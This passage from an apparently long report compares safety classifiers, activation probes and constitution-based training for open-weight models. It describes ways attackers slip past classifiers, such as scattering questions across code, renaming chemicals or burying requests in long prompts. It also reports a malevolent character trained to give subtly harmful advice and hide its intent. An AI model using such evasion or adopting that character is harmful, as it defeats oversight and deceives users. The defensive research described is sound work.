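| Qwen3-8B (before fine-tuning) | 60.7 | 68.8 |
| WildGuard (fixed list) | 20.9 | 80.0 |
| LlamaGuard3 (fixed list) | 13.1 | 72.1 |

WildGuard nearly matches DynaGuard on the standard benchmarks but fails on rules outside its list. LlamaGuard3 does even worse on such rules, although it accepts custom categories. So accepting new rules is not enough, and a classifier also has to be trained to follow unfamiliar ones. DynaGuard's three-point lead over GPT-4o-mini is less impressive, because GPT-4o-mini was small and, by the time of the test, fairly old.

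In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) started with a classifier that has only 0.6 billion weights. They took 1,000 cases from public safety data and rewrote each in several formats, including a single request, a long conversation and a log of an AI agent using tools. They then trained the classifier to represent each case similarly across formats. Its F1 score on Hoover and colleagues' test rose from 56.7 to 74.9. The training changed the classifier's weights and used its internal activations, so the researchers could not have done it with a closed classifier.

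UniGuard's stated confidence also became a better guide to its accuracy. On that test, the two differed by almost 40 percentage points on average before the training and by 6 afterwards. This is useful for the hospital, which might want to act automatically on confident judgements and send the rest to a nurse.

Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, produced SingGuard, a classifier for images as well as text. Bai, He and colleagues (*SingGuard*, 2026) trained it on examples in which the same content is allowed under one set of rules and forbidden under another, so that it could not succeed by memorizing which content is usually bad. In its most careful mode, SingGuard checks the active rules one at a time and records whether the content breaks each one.

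SingGuard got 74% right on a test of 2,000 examples, half of them allowed and half forbidden under the rules supplied. Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose open model, got 65%, and a classifier that always answers "safe" would get 50%. The hardest examples were ones that would normally be allowed but a new rule forbade. SingGuard caught 57% of these and Qwen3-VL-8B caught 38%. When a change in the rules made forbidden content acceptable, SingGuard was right 72% of the time, slightly less often than Qwen3-VL-8B.

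Suppose 60 of the messages that the hospital's general classifier passed ask for advice on doses, and the hospital adds a rule against answering such messages. At SingGuard's rate, the new classifier would catch about 34 of the 60, so the hospital could not rely on the classifier alone.

SingGuard's careful mode took 7.3 seconds per example, and a quick answer took 0.4 seconds. A mixed mode, which reasons at length only when the quick answer is uncertain, took 0.7 seconds and was nearly as accurate as the careful mode. So speed may be less of a problem for policy-reading classifiers than OpenAI's warning suggests.

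### Nineteen classifiers compared

Developers tend to test their classifiers on datasets that favor them. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared 19 classifiers, including downloadable models and commercial services, across eight domains: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code generation, cybersecurity and general regulation. They extracted more than 1,000 rules from over 150 real policy documents. Language models then wrote messages that broke each rule and similar messages that did not.

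No classifier was best in every domain. The smaller version of IBM's Granite Guardian had an F1 of 90 in finance but only about 71 on social media. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 84 in cybersecurity and 34 in education. Microsoft's commercial filter caught none of the violations in finance. Larger versions were not reliably better, since the small versions of Granite Guardian and Llama Guard 3 both beat the larger ones on average. The comparison did not cover healthcare, so our hospital would have to run its own tests.

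Kang and colleagues conclude that the classifiers flag too little text. In the social media domain, average precision was 70% and average recall only 48%. But half of the examples in their data were harmful, so those averages imply that the classifiers wrongly flagged about 20% of the harmless examples, which would be intolerable on an ordinary website. The rate on everyday messages is probably much lower, because the researchers deliberately made the harmless examples similar to the harmful ones. Still, the result doesn't show that false alarms are a minor problem.

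Adding text designed to mislead the classifiers caused even the five strongest to miss some messages they had previously flagged. The failure rates ranged from 20% for WildGuard to 93% for the larger Granite Guardian, both of which are open. A classifier built on the closed GPT-4o failed 65% of the time. Openness does not seem to explain much of this variation.

### A test on real posts

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, come closer to the conditions a site would face. They labelled 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky by hand, using Bluesky's own rules, and found that only 2.7% were harmful.

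Specialized classifiers did badly on these posts. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.14 with its own list of categories and 0.24 when the researchers gave it Bluesky's policy. Llama 4, the general-purpose open model Meta built it from, scored 0.44 with the same policy. Shieldstral, a newer classifier that reads a policy, caught nearly all the harmful posts but flagged 34% of all posts, so only 7% of its flags were right. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) had reported in *Shieldstral* that their small model could match or beat much larger ones with fixed lists. Both results could be true, because F1 depends heavily on the share of harmful examples.

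This result is some evidence against specialized classifiers, but it probably doesn't extend to all of them. Meta trained Llama Guard to check chatbot conversations, which differ from social media posts, and Majumdar and colleagues did not test gpt-oss-safeguard, DynaGuard or SingGuard. The result still suggests that a site should compare any specialized classifier with an ordinary open model that has the site's policy in its prompt.

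When the researchers added Bluesky's detailed rules and exceptions to the category names they gave general-purpose models, the models flagged roughly half as many posts, and F1 rose by up to 25%. The hospital hopes its rule on medical questions will have the same effect. Bluesky's full policy was about 3,000 words, far longer than the page OpenAI recommends for gpt-oss-safeguard, so the best length may depend on the model.

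The researchers also tried replacing the written rules with examples of past decisions, ten for each category. The best models did about as well with the examples as with the rules, but Gemma 4, an open model from Google, ran more than six times slower because it had to process the examples with every post.

### Whose weights have to be open

UniGuard and DynaGuard are good evidence that open weights help people adapt a classifier. In both cases, outsiders took open models, changed their weights and got better classifiers.

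Releasing the guarded model's weights mostly doesn't help people build text classifiers for it, though it can help them build probes. The hospital could put gpt-oss-safeguard around a rented Claude just as well as around an open model.

However, developers make many of these classifiers from general-purpose models. DynaGuard would not exist if Qwen3 had been closed, and because OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss, anyone can try to make their own version of gpt-oss-safeguard. But these models are small. DynaGuard's largest version has 8 billion weights, and Pham and colleagues found that applying their method to models of 4 and 8 billion weights gave only small further gains. The success of open classifiers is therefore a good argument for releasing small and medium-sized models, but a weak one for releasing the most capable models, which are the ones critics worry about.

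Classifier builders also use models that don't refuse, because they need harmful text for training and testing, and ordinary chatbots often won't write it. Pham and colleagues used an uncensored model to write some of UniGuard's training data, and Kang and colleagues used such models to write the harmful messages for their comparison. A closed developer can keep a helpful-only variant for its own staff, but outsiders generally need open weights to get one. The ease of removing refusals, which critics count against open models, therefore gives guardrail builders some help.

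### Prompting a closed model instead

A site that doesn't want to run a classifier could paste its policy into a closed model's prompt and ask whether each message violates the policy. If this works as well as running a classifier, open weights add little even for this guardrail. Several of the tests above included a closed model used this way. In the table, PolicyGuardBench is another test of whether a classifier follows written policies, and PolicyGuard-4B is a small model trained for that task.

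| Test | Open model | Closed model with the same policy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's multi-policy accuracy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b: 46.3% | gpt-5-thinking: 43.2% |
| User-written policies (F1), run by Pham and colleagues | DynaGuard-4B: 75.5 | GPT-5.2: 76.9 |
| PolicyGuardBench (F1), run by Pham and colleagues | PolicyGuard-4B: 87.6 | GPT-5.2: 81.8 |
| Random Bluesky posts (F1), run by Majumdar and colleagues | Gemma 4: 52 | Gemini 3.5: 60 |

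The two approaches are about equally accurate. The large gap in the last row is less reliable because it is based on only about 27 harmful posts. Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5 caught the same share of them, and Gemma 4 raised roughly ten more false alarms in 1,000 posts. GPT-5.6, another closed model, scored only 41 on the same test. The open models in the other three rows are specialized, and such models can fail badly outside their field. For example, PolicyGuard-4B scored 7 on a test with logs of AI agents, while GPT-5.2 scored 67.

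So a closed model with a written policy would give most sites most of the accuracy of an open classifier. The open classifier's remaining advantages are practical, and how much they matter depends on the site.

The hospital chose an open model for privacy, and Hoover and colleagues give privacy as a reason for open classifiers too. The advantage is smaller if the hospital rents its main model, because its messages go to the provider anyway. Even then, a local classifier could stop messages that contain patients' records before they are sent.

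Cost matters more to a large platform. Gemini 3.5 cost about $49 to check the Bluesky study's 4,000 posts with the full policy, or roughly $120 per 10,000 posts. Gemma 4 checked 49 posts a minute on the researchers' own machines, so 10,000 would take about three and a half hours. A small business may well prefer to pay the $120, but a site with millions of posts a day would not.

An open classifier is also stable and shows its probabilities, both of which participants in the Columbia Convening valued. Pham and colleagues could not measure how well calibrated GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were, because the providers did not reveal the models' probabilities. A site with thousands of labelled decisions can also fine-tune an open classifier on them. OpenAI suggests in its own advice that this would often work better than having a classifier rely on the written policy alone.

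### Switching the classifier off

These advantages help only deployers who want a classifier. Any deployer can switch off its own classifier, however good open text classifiers become. A fraudster running gpt-oss doesn't need to switch one off, because gpt-oss-safeguard is a separate download.

Publishing a classifier also lets people who want to evade it study which text it flags and which it allows. A deployer can respond by changing its policy or fine-tuning its own copy, which will then differ from the public one.

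## Safety classifiers that read a model's internal activity

Unlike a text classifier, a probe requires access to the activations of the model it will guard, and open weights give outsiders that access. If open weights help people develop safeguards, as the signers of the July letter claim, the help should be most obvious with probes.

### How a probe learns

Probes began as a research tool. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers in the late 2010s trained small classifiers on activations to test whether these encoded features such as grammar and sentence length. It urges caution about what can be concluded from finding such information. A guardrail can work even if this isn't fully understood, but a probe that relies on the wrong clue will fail when that clue is missing.

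In full, the weighted sum and the logistic function that make up a linear probe are:

z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A z of −3 gives a p of 0.05, 0 gives 0.5 and 3 gives 0.95.

Training sets the w's and b, using the activations from messages that the builder has labelled harmful (y = 1) or harmless (y = 0). For each message, the training program shifts every w a little:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + η · (y − p) · hᵢ

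If a harmful message gets a p of 0.2, the gap y − p is 0.8, and the program raises the weights on activations that were positive and lowers those on activations that were negative. A similar message will then score higher. If p is already close to y, the weights barely change. A few hundred labelled messages can be enough to train a usable probe.

The builder also needs a threshold score for flagging messages. The hospital could run 1,000 harmless messages through its model and set the threshold at the tenth-highest score, which flags 1% of them. Researchers often compare probes by AUC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

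### What a probe costs

The main attraction of probes is that they cost almost nothing to run. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, work through an example with a probe that reads every layer. They take a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, the dimensions they give for Google's open Gemma 3 27B. The probe does one multiplication and one addition for each activation:

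2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A separate text classifier with 4 billion weights uses each weight about once per token, again for a multiplication and an addition:

2 × 4,000,000,000 = 8 billion operations per token

The probe therefore needs about 21,000 times less computation. The same calculation for gpt-oss-120b gives about 207,000 operations per token. This advantage holds only for someone already running the model, because the model has to compute the activations anyway to write its answer. Running a second large model just to read its activations would remove the advantage.

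### Anthropic's system for Claude

Cunningham and colleagues work at Anthropic, and their probes read closed models, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. They set out to improve Constitutional Classifiers, a 2025 system that used one language model to check requests and another to check answers. The constitution here is a set of written rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic uses it to generate artificial conversations and trains the classifiers on them. Unlike a policy-reading classifier, they learn the rules only from examples, so changing the constitution requires new examples and more training.

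Classifiers that checked requests and answers separately missed some attacks. One attacker scattered a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program. Others had the model refer to chemicals as food flavourings, so the answer looked innocent to a classifier that had not seen the request. Cunningham and colleagues caught many of these attacks with a classifier that reads the answer together with the request, but it cost 50% more to run. They then made the system cheaper by putting a small classifier in front of a larger one, as OpenAI does, and in the final version the small classifier is a probe.

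The probe scores every token as the model writes, so it can stop an answer partway through. This makes training harder, because each label covers a whole conversation. A harmful answer usually begins with harmless words, and ordinary training would penalize the probe for calling those words harmless. The researchers therefore averaged z over the last 16 tokens, which also stops one odd token from raising an alarm, and gave each position t in the text a weight in training:

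weight(t) = e^(z̄(t)) / sum of e^(z̄) over all positions

Here z̄ is the averaged score. Positions with high scores count heavily and those with low scores hardly count, so false alarms in a harmless conversation carry a severe penalty.

On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, the probe did almost as well as a text classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the probe with the text classifier worked better than using either alone or combining two text classifiers, apparently because the probe and the text classifier make different mistakes. This is good evidence that access to activations can improve detection as well as saving compute.

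In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges to the text classifier, and the system adds the two scores with roughly equal weight. To test each version, Anthropic offered testers rewards of up to $35,000 for getting past it. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

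| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and answer | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and convincing, but the gain in security is less certain because testers found so few vulnerabilities. At the third system's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding only one could easily be luck. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions between campaigns. Still, in roughly 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that got the final system to answer all eight questions in that much detail.

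### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind's task was harder because requests for help with hacking closely resemble requests for help defending against it. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect the hacking requests. The probes monitor only what users send, not the model's answers.

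Their main difficulty was long prompts. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, so an attacker can hide one harmful request in a large amount of ordinary code. If a probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, the ordinary code outweighs the request. A linear probe of this kind, trained on short prompts, missed 99% of the long attacks. Training on long prompts helped but cost 22 times as much. Kramár and colleagues instead had the probe average its scores over windows of ten tokens and use the highest average, which reduced the share of missed attacks to 3%. Their probe first passes the activations through a small neural network, so it is no longer purely linear.

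The thresholds were set to minimize a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. The chosen probe had a weighted error of 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for asking Gemini 2.5 Flash itself to judge each prompt, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. Using the probe for the clear cases and Flash for the uncertain 8% gave a lower error than either alone, although the uncertainty in these estimates is wide.

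The chosen probe did worse than its average on attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. It missed 42% of them, while Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do little against attackers who adapt. Google has nevertheless put probes into the public versions of Gemini, which is sensible if the alternative is to check far fewer prompts.

Besides access to their models' weights, Google had samples of real traffic and requests labelled by security experts, and Anthropic paid people to attack its system. A hospital with an open model can read the model's activations but would have to find or make similar data and attacks.

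### Larger models make better probes

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) gives the first systematic answer to how many labelled messages the hospital would need. Wei works at Anthropic and helped lead the work on Claude's classifiers, but this study used 20 open models from five families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. The researchers trained probes for six tasks, including spotting jailbreaks and harmful requests, with 32 to a million labels each.

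They measured error as 1 − AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a harmful and a harmless example the wrong way round. With plenty of labels, the error falls to a floor that depends on the model's size:

E(N) = A · N^(−α)

N is the number of weights in billions. For telling true statements from false ones with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, A was 0.15 and α was 0.22, so each doubling of the model's size lowers the floor by about 14%. With only D labels, the error is higher:

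E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N)

B was 3,400 for the same task. With 2,000 labels, the formula gives an error of about 0.26 for a model with 7 billion weights and 0.13 for one with 72 billion. The constants differ between tasks and families, so the hospital could not reuse these numbers, but it could measure a few small models of a family and extrapolate. In Wu and Wei's tests, such extrapolation predicted the error for the next larger model to within 0.02 in 72% of cases.

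On a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, a simple probe that reads the last token at one layer did better than the all-layer probe from Anthropic's system when there were fewer than about 9,000 labels. A hospital with a few thousand labelled messages should therefore probably start with the simple probe.

Small models are good enough for most text classifiers, but a probe improves with the size of the model it monitors. This is somewhat reassuring for people who deploy large open models, but it is a weak argument for releasing them, because the better probe mainly helps to contain risks that the release itself creates.

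### Trigger words

Probes that score well on data like their training data can fail on other data. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The probes got more than 98% right on new examples from the datasets they had trained on, but their accuracy often fell sharply on other datasets. One probe on a Llama model with 70 billion weights scored 99.4% on familiar data but caught only 0.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set.

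The researchers suspected that the probes had learned how harmful requests are usually worded, so they had GPT-4o turn harmful requests into harmless ones with the same structure, such as changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless requests so that they no longer resembled the originals, the probes classified most of them as harmless. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

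A simple program that counted words did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that probes learn surface patterns. It also shows that the training data made the task too easy, since a probe could do well on it without learning anything subtler than word counts. Better data would fix this. Wu and Wei built a dataset of pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label, so that a request about printing passable banknotes is paired with one about printing stage money. Probes still learned to tell the two kinds of request apart.

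Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested four open models and found that better data solves only part of the problem. He trained probes on 450 harmful and harmless prompts, with alarming words in both groups. On kinds of prompt he had held back from training, the probes reached an AUC of 0.88 to 0.93, while the best classifier that saw only the text reached 0.73. On prompts from another source, the probes' AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, and the text classifier's to 0.64. The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions but 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. Such false alarms would be a serious fault in a hospital, where patients have good reasons to ask about overdoses and poisons.

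Part of the problem is the threshold. One that Tsatsos set to catch 90% of the harmful prompts in the first collection caught only 19% to 34% of those in the second. *False Sense of Security* reports accuracy at a fixed threshold, so the threshold may also explain some of the collapse there.

No threshold will help if scores depend more on a request's topic than on its intent. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) compares 450 pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the same subjects. A harmful request can score above its harmless partner and still score below harmless requests on other subjects. In an invented example, a harmful question about poisons might score 0.8 and a harmless one 0.6, while a harmful question about lock-picking scores 0.5 and a harmless one 0.3. A threshold of 0.55 would block the harmless question about poisons and allow the harmful one about lock-picking. Probes are better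 at spotting risky subjects than at judging requests, which is a good reason to leave the final decision to a fuller classifier, as Anthropic and Google do.

*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), from the security company Zenity, is the most direct reply to the trigger-word criticism. Its method adds a short instruction after the user's message telling the model to classify the message, reads the probe at that point, and removes the instruction before the model answers. On three open models and kinds of attack missing from the training data, this raised AUC by up to about 4 points. Asking the model to sort messages into "malicious" and "benign" gave no higher AUC than using the labels "A" and "B", so the gain does not come from attack vocabulary. This is a partial answer at best, because David and Fomin do not claim that their probe reads real harmfulness, and the benefit was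 small on the Qwen model.

### When the model changes

A deployer who fine-tunes a model changes its activations, which may make the existing probe less accurate. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models, altered the models in twelve ways and tested the probes again. Storing the weights at lower precision to save memory rarely made the probes worse. Fine-tuning lowered AUC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Across all the changes, probes for personal information degraded most, and probes that separate unsafe requests from similar-looking safe ones degraded least.

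Retraining the probes on the new activations usually recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, so the new model still represented the information, but differently. Duan also found a repair that needs no new labels. He ran the same texts through the old and new models, fitted a formula that converts the new activations into the old ones, and fed the converted activations to the old probe. This repaired all 111 damaged cases he tried it on.

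Tsatsos got a more reassuring result, even though the models he tested had been changed more. He took probes from base models and applied them to successors that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled from its R1 model. The direction in the activations that separates safe prompts from unsafe ones had turned by 30 to 35 degrees, yet AUC on the first set of prompts changed by no more than about 0.01. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Duan tested four kinds of probe at six fixed layers, including some that read the model poorly, while Tsatsos tested one kind at the layers where it worked best.

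A classifier's false alarm rate can change sharply after a model update even if its AUC stays stable. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced each open model with an updated version. The false alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by half or more in one. AUC never changed by more than 0.006, but in the worst case the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. With the hospital's 9,900 harmless messages, that increase would mean about 1,500 false alarms instead of 100.

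The hospital could fix this by running its stored harmless messages through the new model and choosing a new threshold. It would need to reset the threshold even after Duan's repair, because Shire and Kim found that converting the activations often leaves the false alarm rate far from its target. The hospital decides when its model changes, so it can schedule the check.

People may also be able to share probes between models. Lee and Kondor (2026) prove in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that if two models give identical scores to every possible next token, then under fairly mild conditions their final activations differ only by a linear transformation and a shift. Any linear probe for one model therefore has an exact counterpart for the other. Real models only approximate this, but they moved safety probes from a Qwen model to a Mistral model without new labels. If the method proves reliable,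 one good probe could serve deployers of many open models.

### Who had the access already

A provider can always read its own model's activations, so Anthropic and Google could build probes without releasing any weights. Their systems, the two most tested so far, guard closed models. Releasing weights lets more people build probes.

Spreading it lets the hospital build a probe for its own rules, which Anthropic's weapons probe would not enforce, and lets outsiders check the method. Nearly all the evidence above about trigger words, outdated probes and drifting thresholds comes from open models, and closed providers can use it to improve their own systems. An earlier study of classification instructions covered only GPT-4o, a closed model, and open weights let David and Fomin extend it to three model families. This supports the signers' premise that outsiders find weaknesses, though these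 weaknesses are in the probes, not the models.

Releasing weights helps users build probes less than the number of downloads suggests. A hospital that uses an open model through a hosting company would need the host's help to build a probe. A closed provider could also let customers train probes on its machines, much as some providers sell fine-tuning. The hospital would then not need the weights, but it would have to give the provider its labelled messages.

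As with a text classifier, whoever runs the model can remove the probe by not running it, and the model loses none of its abilities. Open weights may also help the fraudster attack the hospital's website, since he can train a similar probe on the same model and revise his messages until they get past it.

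## Written principles trained into an open model

Text classifiers and probes are separate from the model they guard. Someone who has the weights can also retrain the model itself to follow a constitution. Anthropic used a constitution to train its weapons classifiers too, but to determine which answers to block rather than to shape the answers a model writes.

### How constitutional training works

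The method comes from *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic. They wanted a chatbot that would decline harmful requests and explain why, without paying people to label harmful answers. They started with a helpful-only variant and took it through these steps:

1. The model answers a harmful request. In the paper's example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
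2. The researchers tell the model to criticize its answer according to one of their principles. It writes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
3. They tell it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The new answer advises against hacking.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until they have four revisions, each time picking one of 16 principles at random.
5. They fine-tune a fresh model on the original requests paired with the revised answers.

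The criticisms are not in the training data, so the new model learns to give the revised answer straight away. Bai and colleagues did this for about 183,000 harmful requests and mixed in ordinary helpful answers to keep the model useful.

In the second stage, the new model writes two answers to each request. Another model reads both, together with a principle such as choosing what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say, and picks A or B. The researchers turn its probabilities into a label:

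label = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

For example, if the judging model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.2, the label is 0.75 in favour of A. A third model learns to predict these labels, and training rewards the chatbot for answers that this model scores highly.

Human evaluators judged the constitutional models less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human labels. They were also rarely evasive, but with too much training they became preachy or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

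Bai and colleagues found that the model's self-criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, and that skipping them made almost no difference in large models, though they helped small ones. A constitution can also be short. Adding principles did not noticeably make the revisions more harmless, and *C3AI* (2025), which presents a way to choose and test principles, produced an effective constitution with 15 of an original 58.

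### Llama 3 8B

The largest model in that work had 52 billion weights, and Anthropic did not release it. *Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) repeated the procedure on Meta's open Llama 3 8B, using about 10,000 revised conversations and 5,000 pairs of answers that GPT-4o had judged.

Zhang replaced the last part of the second stage with direct preference optimization, a simpler method that trains the chatbot on the pairs themselves. For each pair, training reduces this error:

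L = −log σ(β · [Δ(preferred) − Δ(rejected)])

Δ is the logarithm of how many times more likely the model is to write an answer than it was before this stage. σ is the logistic function from the formula for a probe, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its earlier version. Before training, both Δs are 0 and L is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and the gap between the Δs grows to 20, L falls to 0.13, so widening the gap further would lower L only slightly.

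The share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer fell from 71% to 42%, which is still far too high for a hospital's website. Helpfulness fell by 9.8%, from 6.05 to 5.46 out of ten on a standard test with two rounds of conversation. About four-fifths of this loss was in the second round.

The model also showed signs of collapse, a deterioration that can happen when models train on model-written text. It would end an answer by repeatedly wishing the user a great day. Zhang traced this to repeated emojis in the revised answers, which the model had learned to imitate. The repetition may also explain some of the loss in the second round, since the model had to continue from its own cluttered first answer.

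Zhang suggests that only larger models can improve themselves in this way, but one training run with a known fault in its data is not enough evidence for that. Someone could remove the emojis from the data and train the model again, or have a better model write the answers.

### Eleven characters

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) took the second route in *Open Character Training*. AI companies already train their chatbots to have a particular character but have not published full details of how. Maiya and colleagues published an open version, with code, and tried it on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

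The researchers wrote eleven constitutions by hand, each with about ten statements in the first person. Most describe a manner, such as being sarcastic, poetic or nonchalant. Three are about values and describe a loving character, a malevolent one, and one devoted to human flourishing. The last of these includes the statement "I always do what is best for humanity".

Training had two stages. In the first, a larger open model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered a set of prompts with the constitution in its instructions, and the small model answered the same prompts without the constitution. The researchers then used direct preference optimization to make the small model prefer the larger model's answers to its own.

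In the second stage, the small model generated 10,000 letters, diary entries and other reflections on its character, along with 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself, and then trained on all of them. The reflections filled in details that the constitution left out. The conversations were more varied, which reduced the kind of collapse that Zhang saw.

To test how deeply each character was ingrained, Maiya and colleagues added instructions such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." to users' messages. A classifier then tried to identify which of the eleven characters had produced each answer. The researchers compared full character training with two simpler methods. Putting the constitution in the model's instructions often failed, and the model went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant. Activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's activations as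 it runs, held up well on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. Full character training did best on average.

In another test, the original model gave the first answer, the user typed "Tell me more", and the trained model had to continue in character. The table shows the classifier's F1 score on those continuations and how often another model judged the trained model's answers more coherent than those from the simpler methods.

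| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| In character after "Tell me more", first stage only (F1) | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| In character after "Tell me more", both stages (F1) | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than with instructions | 89% | 93% | 57% |
| More coherent than with steering | 78% | 94% | 82% |

The gain from the second stage is large and consistent. The coherence results are weaker evidence, because the judge was GLM 4.5 Air, the model whose answers the small models had been trained to prefer. On Gemma, the advantage over instructions is small enough to be due to chance.

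These tests are also about tone. A patient who wants advice on doses is more likely to tell the hospital's assistant that he is a nurse, or that it is an emergency, than to ask it to stop being poetic. Maiya and colleagues did not test whether a model keeps to a trained-in rule when users make such claims, so the hospital would have to test that before relying on the rule.

Training each character took only about 14 million tokens of text, roughly a millionth of the amount used in the Swiss model Apertus's initial training.

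### The Swiss charter

*Apertus* (2025) describes two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, from a publicly funded group that includes the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL. The group released the training data and code as well as the weights. It also wrote a constitution, the Swiss AI Charter, because it thought existing training data did not reflect the values of a particular country's users.

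The charter has eleven articles and is a little over two pages long. The team drew on Swiss traditions such as neutrality, consensus-building and multilingualism. Some articles, like the one on collective decision-making, reflect these traditions, but others, including those on accuracy, courtesy and preventing harm, would suit a chatbot in any country.

The team then asked 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow each article. Agreement averaged 97.3%, excluding neutral answers. It was lowest, at 92.6%, for the article on educating people without giving licensed professional advice, which is similar to the hospital's rule about doses. The survey shows that few people object to the charter, but it doesn't show that the public chose it, because respondents could not add or reword articles. It is also hard to disagree that chatbots should be accurate and polite. The team says it plans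 to open the charter to wider participation.

The team applied the charter mainly to controversial questions. Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, picked out the controversial prompts from an existing set, and the team added more from two other collections, which made about 73,000 in all. Several open models answered these, as did Apertus itself. Qwen3 then read the charter with each answer and rated the answer from 1 to 9. The team averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability p that Qwen3 gave each one:

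score = 1·p(1) + 2·p(2) + … + 9·p(9)

It then converted each score into a rank among ten answers that Apertus had written to the same question:

reward = (number of the ten that score no higher) / 10

Training made answers with high rewards more likely. The rank matters because some questions are harder than others, so a score of 6 might be excellent for one and poor for another.

A Chinese model's scores therefore determined what Swiss neutrality meant in practice. The team tested the model's judging by using Qwen3 to make good answers progressively worse and checking whether the scores fell. This tests whether the judge detects bad answers, but not whether it interprets the charter as Swiss people would. Having a panel of Swiss residents rate a few hundred answers would have been a better check.

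The team also ran general safety tests, which do not measure how closely the model follows the charter. On HarmBench, where a lower score is better, the larger Apertus scored 10.3 on plain harmful requests and 36.2 on human-written jailbreaks. These scores are similar to those of other open models, though Qwen2.5 72B scored 10.1 on the same jailbreaks.

The team did not try to make Apertus resist jailbreaks. *Apertus* explains that anyone can undo such training in an open model, so deployers' guardrails have to provide this protection. The premise is correct, but it is a weak reason to leave the training out. The hospital's patients cannot retrain the hospital's model, so a model that resists jailbreaks would protect them even if a fraudster could undo the training on his own copy.

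### A malevolent constitution

Constitutional training does not depend on the principles being good. Bai and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that their method would also "make it easier to train pernicious systems". *Open Character Training* demonstrates this on a small scale with a malevolent character, whose constitution describes an assistant that enjoys causing harm, gives plausible advice that turns out badly, and conceals its intentions. The researchers trained it with the same code and the same two stages as the loving character.

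The malevolent Llama's responses were subtle. When a user wrote that she had had enough of her husband, it sympathized and encouraged her to see the marriage as suffocating, whereas a badly trained GPT-4o in an earlier study had suggested violence. Maiya and colleagues restricted access to the weights of their riskier models but published the code and the constitution.

The malevolent models did worse on some standard tests. Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 67 to 54, though Qwen's hardly changed. The researchers suspect that the models had learned to give subtly wrong answers, as their constitution favours, rather than being less able because of their bad character. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this reading, since it found that training in a malicious character left MMLU scores almost unchanged.

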